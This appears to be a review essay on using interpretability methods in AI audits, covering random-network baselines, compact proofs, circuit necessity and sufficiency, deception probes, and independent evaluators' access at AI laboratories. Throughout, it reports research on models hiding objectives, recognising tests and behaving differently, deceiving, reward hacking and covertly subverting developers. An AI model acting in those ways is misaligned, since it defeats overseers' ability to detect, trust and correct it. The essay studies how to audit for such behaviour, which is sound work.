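### Comparing with random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis linked parts of its brain to the emotions in the photographs, because it didn't correct for the large number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that AI research has a similar problem, because several of its methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

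The paper proposes applying the same method to B randomised copies of the network and calculating

p = (1 + the number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1).

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048.

One experiment trains simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of the language model BERT. The probes did much better than guessing on every layer, but on no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 random copies of BERT. The likely reason is that even random layers pass on information about which words a review contains. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random copies.

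The paper calls this comparison a low bar, because a trained network can differ from a random one and still have several explanations. It recommends reporting all the explanations that fit the evidence, along with the uncertainty from the choice of data and methods. Certification controls the error from sampling prompts, but it doesn't show that an explanation is unique. The claim "these three heads suffice" would remain true even if ten other sets also sufficed.

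### Proofs that cover every input

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) sought a stronger guarantee. They tried to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs, using an explanation of the model to keep the proof short. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to report the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head does this by attending most to the largest number and copying it.

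The simplest proof runs the model on all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) inputs. Shorter proofs use the explanation to check the attention scores and the copying separately, and assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check attention and copying separately | About 34 million | 95.3% |
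| Use more of the explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The models are equally accurate in every row, but shorter proofs guarantee less. With a cruder bound on one leftover part, the guarantee fell to a worthless 0.0003%.

Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of small, unexplained errors as a central obstacle. Suppose 100 leftover terms each raise or lower a logit by 0.1, with random signs. Together they typically shift the logit by about 1, but a proof that uses only their sizes has to allow for a shift of 10. If the right answer leads by 5 before these terms are added, the model will almost always be right, but the proof will fail. In a deeper network, later layers also transform the errors from earlier ones, so the proof has to allow for every way they might combine. To tighten the bound, researchers would have to understand how the errors interact, even if each one is small.

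He and colleagues cite more recent work by Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), who apply formal verification to the automated discovery of circuits.

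## When is a model understood well enough to audit?

An auditor can't run a large language model on every possible input, so an audit must rely on a limited number of tests. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as comparing evidence with a specified claim. The auditor also needs a scope, which sets out the parts of the system to examine, and criteria for deciding whether the evidence supports the claim.

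How well an auditor must understand a model therefore depends on the claim being audited. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) considers behavioural tests sufficient, without any account of the mechanism, for claims about bias, robustness or the presence of a capability, but insufficient for the claim that a model has no hidden objective. A model that hides its objective during testing produces the same test results as a model without one.

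### Four statements an audit might make

Suppose a coding model sometimes writes a security flaw into a program, and an auditor traces the flaw to a few attention heads. The audit report could then make any of four statements:

| Statement | How a missed interaction could make it false | Test needed |
|---|---|---|
| This head drove this output | Another head would have produced the flaw anyway | Replace the head's activation, alone and together with likely substitutes |
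| These heads explain the flaws on these inputs | They depend on other heads, or a second group does the same job | On new inputs, keep only these heads, then remove only these heads |
| Disabling these heads will stop the flaws | A backup takes over | Disable them, then search the altered model again |
| The model has no other mechanism for writing flaws | The other mechanism works only when several parts are active together | No finite set of tests is enough without further assumptions |

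The statement about a single head is the easiest to check. If replacing the head's activation removes the flaw, the output depended on that head, at least relative to the replacement value. If the flaw remains, the head may still have contributed, because a backup head can take over, as in the IOI circuit. An attribution score can't replace this test, because contributions that cancel can produce a score near zero. This is why it was risky to read Shapley values near zero as "no effect" in the study of cancer drug trials.

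For the claim that a group of heads explains a behaviour, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define two scores. If M is the average strength of the behaviour, then

necessity = 1 − M(group ablated) / M(intact model)

sufficiency = M(everything else ablated) / M(intact model).

The difference between the two scores also measures an interaction. If ablating everything removes the behaviour, necessity minus sufficiency corresponds to the noising effect minus the denoising effect, as a share of M(intact model). A positive difference suggests synergy with the rest of the model, and a negative one suggests redundancy.

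Suppose the coding model writes flaws into 50% of test programs. The rate is 45% when only the suspected heads are left intact, and 40% when only those heads are disabled. Sufficiency is therefore 0.9 and necessity is 0.2. Necessity minus sufficiency is −0.7, which suggests strong redundancy, though some of the gap could come from measuring a rate instead of logits. An audit report that gave only the sufficiency score would suggest that the auditor had found the cause, even though disabling these heads would prevent only a fifth of the flaws.

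Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time. They attribute this partly to redundant pathways.

A common rule for choosing circuits makes the problem worse for anyone who wants to disable a behaviour. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes this rule as a minimality condition, which requires that removing any single component from a circuit make it a worse match for the model. As in the OR game, a minimal circuit can't contain both of two redundant parts, so it tends to leave out backups that the auditor would also have to disable.

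The condition can also let in components that aren't needed. If one component adds 2 to the output and another subtracts 2, removing either makes the match worse, so both pass, but removing both changes nothing.

Wang and colleagues' search for the backup name movers is a better template for this kind of audit. The auditor would disable the suspected heads, look for new causes of the flaws in the altered model, and repeat until the flaws no longer appear. The auditor would also have to check what other abilities the model has lost. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring this with a specificity score, which divides the effect on the target behaviour by the total effect on that behaviour and a set of others.

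### Proving that something is absent

The claim that no other mechanism exists is much harder to test. Suppose an SAE finds 1,000 features in the coding model, and a hidden mechanism works only when three particular features are active. Activating the features one at a time takes 1,000 tests, and activating them in pairs takes another 499,500, but neither would reveal the mechanism. Testing every set of three would take about 166 million tests.

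Activating a random half of the features in each test would be faster. Any three features would all be active in about one test out of eight, so 23 tests would have a 95% chance of catching a mechanism that needs three features. For a mechanism that needs 20, the same approach would take about 3 million tests.

These figures assume that the model still works with half its features activated at random, that no other feature blocks the mechanism, and that the auditor would recognise a flaw in the output. The first assumption is especially doubtful, given how badly models perform when researchers replace many activations at once. The auditor also has to assume a limit on how many features the mechanism needs, because the test results can't establish one.

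Sampling ordinary inputs can show only that flaws are rare on similar inputs. If 3,000 programs drawn at random contain no flaw, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 programs drawn in the same way are flawed. The model could still contain a mechanism that responds to one rare phrase.

Access to a model's internals lets an auditor run more kinds of tests, including joint ablations. It doesn't remove the problem that Seth and Sankarapu describe for behavioural tests, since single ablations can't reveal a perfectly dormant backup. The certified results for language models have a similar limit, since they show whether small sets of heads suffice for a behaviour but don't show that a model has no hidden behaviour.

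### What laboratories have done

In March 2025, Anthropic published an exercise in which teams tried to discover an objective that others had deliberately trained into a model. According to Seth and Sankarapu, teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the data. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the tools, because access to the data also differed. The exercise also tests whether auditors can find something that is present, whereas an auditor who finds nothing in an ordinary model doesn't know whether there was anything to find.

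In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. When Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in use.

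The main caveat is that the training directly rewards only accurate reconstruction, not true or readable descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts. They also tested AI agents on investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the new tool did better than the baselines and could succeed even without the model's training data.

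A description of an activation also doesn't show what later layers do with it. "The model believes this is a test" could accurately describe an activation that has no effect on the answer, or one that affects it only in combination with another activation. To show that the activation changed the model's behaviour, an auditor would have to alter it and measure the result.

A linear probe is a simpler tool that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and flags the response if the sum is high enough. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95–99% of strategically deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. A probe's practical value also depends on how rare deception is. If 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive, the probe catches at least 95 of them but also flags 999 honest ones, so only about 9% of the responses it flags are deceptive.

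A linear probe is also an additive detector. If deception corresponded to exactly one of two features being active, as in two-bit parity, no weighted sum of the two could identify it reliably. The high detection rates suggest that the deception in that study had a simpler signal, but other kinds of deception may not.

Probes can be useful without a full account of the mechanism. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire built probes on this signal to detect cheating as it happens. People can then inspect the flagged outputs and check whether the model cheated, without knowing how the signal arose.

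### What outside assessors can see

All the tests on heads in the coding example involve reading and changing activations. Outside assessors have rarely been able to do this. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* distinguishes three kinds of access:

- Black-box access lets the auditor query the system and see its outputs.
- White-box access adds internal information such as weights and activations.
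- Outside-the-box access covers code, documents, data and the developer's own test results.

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described access to model internals as "currently highly limited". Many independent organisations worked through public interfaces or had brief access just before a release.

For example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses frontier AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model and a "railfree" version through an interface, along with the model's unedited written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. The list of what OpenAI provided doesn't include weights or activations. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report before it was published.

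In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" in the autumn. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as the company does.

The team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto their reports, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. But Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

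Redactions can remove much of the evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Similar redactions in a report on a circuit could keep readers from checking which combinations of components the assessors had tested.

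OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms. Depending on the assessment, the assessors receive model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring records and discussions with staff. Their tasks differ:

| Assessor | Task |
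|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and test its monitoring |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations |
| Goodfire | Analyse model internals to monitor and debug training |

Goodfire has the one task devoted to the models' internal mechanisms. It will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work. The public is therefore likely to learn more about the models' behaviour and training than about their mechanisms.

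Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims: that training didn't encourage subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The claims about tests and internal use are easier to check than a claim that no hidden mechanism exists, because they concern a finite set of tests and a record of past use. Both could be true of a model that would still subvert its developers in an untested situation.

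Apollo's team can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a shorter, six-week project.

Critics say these terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access he had described. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily.

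More access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee better conclusions. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) tests whether audit reports written by language models rely on internal evidence from a different case. The passage under review and the marking criteria stay the same, so any change in the report comes from the evidence. Auditors could apply the same check to attribution scores by swapping in the scores from another prompt. If the report's conclusion stays the same, the original scores didn't support it.

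### What the law requires

Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and other governance instruments, and discuss seven in detail, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. By their coding, three of these seven accept only behavioural tests as evidence, and the other four accept behavioural tests together with documents. On this reading, none requires an account of a model's mechanism.

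The EU's AI Act comes closest in its wording. Article 14 requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to be able to "correctly interpret" its output. But Seth and Sankarapu point out that it sets no standard for how accurate an interpretation must be and gives no method for checking its accuracy. Under a permissive reading, a heatmap that scores each word separately could satisfy this requirement, even if the words mattered only in combination.

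They argue that the law nevertheless relies on claims that need internal evidence, such as the absence of hidden objectives. They use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access such claims require and the access independent assessors have. In their view, California widened this gap when it replaced SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have required a third party to determine safety, with SB 53, which relies on disclosure and incident reports.

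Illinois has since passed SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Whether an auditor looks inside the model will still depend on the claims being audited, the criteria and the auditor's access, so companies and auditors may have to settle much of this before 2028.

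### Proposals for better evidence

Lan and colleagues begin their case for common standards with two peer-reviewed studies that reached opposite conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right but had used methods that weren't comparable. An auditor who had read only one of the first two studies would have had no reason to doubt it.

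They propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, criticisms and negative results at any time, and a system that records which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. For activation patching, they recommend using several sets of prompts and reporting how much the results vary. They warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and say that an audit system needs testing before anyone trusts it.

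Other proposals would match the wording of a claim to the strength of its evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses Pearl's causal ladder, whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals. "This probe responds when the model deceives" is a claim about association, "ablating these heads reduces deception" is a claim about an intervention, and "without this head, the model would have answered honestly here" is a counterfactual claim. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, the researchers compared the rung of each claim with the rung its method could support. Cautious wording didn't lower a claim's rung, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes".

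The ladder is a useful check, but it doesn't measure how well a study handles interactions. Ablating one head and ablating every pair of heads are both interventions, although the second supports much stronger claims about redundancy. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) proposes that researchers state what must be true for their experiment to identify the cause, which would help. For example, researchers who rely on single ablations would have to state their assumption that no other component takes over when one is removed.

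Barez and colleagues recommend reporting five things about an explanation: how well its scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour it covers, how stable it is, whether the components are necessary and sufficient, and whether people can use it. They also recommend comparing each circuit with random sets of components of the same size. They acknowledge that the thresholds for success may be arbitrary and that a full evaluation may take too much computation for large studies.

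Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for additive attributions to input features. Three items define the question: the exact output, the features and the reference input. Four describe the method, including how it represents an absent feature and how much its sampling varies. The last three cover evidence: a check that the scores change when the model's weights or training labels are randomised, a measure of accuracy or stability, and the known weaknesses that apply. In their credit model example, they use the last item to warn that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated.

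No item covers the size of the interactions. Interactions may affect the accuracy measures, because some of these compare the scores with the effect of changing several features together, but a poor result could have other causes. An eleventh item could be the share of variance that the best additive fit leaves unexplained, which Ma and colleagues measured for SAE features. Authors would have to report how many features they removed at a time, because this affects which interactions the measurement captures.

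Seth and Sankarapu want assessors to receive three kinds of internal evidence before a model's release: linear probes, activation patching, and comparisons of the model before and after training. They propose starting with a pilot within existing voluntary agreements, and legally limiting the weight given to behavioural evidence. Activation patching would need to include noising, denoising, and some joint patches, or it would miss the same components that one-at-a-time tests miss in research.

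The timing of access matters too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model come too late, because companies may use a model internally long before they release it. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo proposes building assessments around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or disprove. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Continuous assessment would suit claims about mechanisms, since interactions can change during training and a circuit identified earlier may no longer describe the current model.

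### How much should an audit rely on interpretability?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped that interpretability could reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He compared this ambitious goal to a brain scan that would reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive. Such a scan is appealing because a model can learn to behave well in a test, and examining its internals might reveal what it would do elsewhere.

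Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that neither internal nor behavioural methods are likely to provide high confidence that a model isn't deceptive. He still considers interpretability one useful layer of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes his team's shift from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them.

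Several checks provide more protection than one only if they fail in different cases. If a behavioural test and a probe each miss 10% of deceptive models independently, together they miss 1%, but if they miss the same models, they still miss 10%. Using two attribution methods that both ignore interactions may therefore add little over using one, while a joint ablation could catch what both miss.

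Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the ambitious goal more firmly in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that large models, like other complex systems, may not reduce to mechanisms a person can understand, and that researchers should study them at a higher level. The results on interactions partly support this view, since the number of possible terms grows exponentially and even the IOI circuit is incomplete. But when Ma and colleagues removed SAE features from one layer, single effects explained nearly all the variance, so some parts of a model can be described briefly and accurately.

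The critique is strongest against claims that require a complete explanation, such as the claim that a model has no hidden mechanism. It is weaker when an explanation only has to suggest what to test. If an auditor uses a partial circuit to choose which heads to disable and the flaws stop, the experiment is evidence even if the explanation of those heads later turns out to be wrong. But people may treat the partial explanation as complete, and Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the field's risks.

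They also suggest measuring whether an explanation helps by giving it to some people and not others, then asking both groups to predict what the model will do on new inputs. The explanation's value is the difference in accuracy between the groups. For an audit, participants could instead predict the effect of disabling several components together. For the name movers and their backups, a participant who added up the single effects would have predicted only about half of the actual damage.
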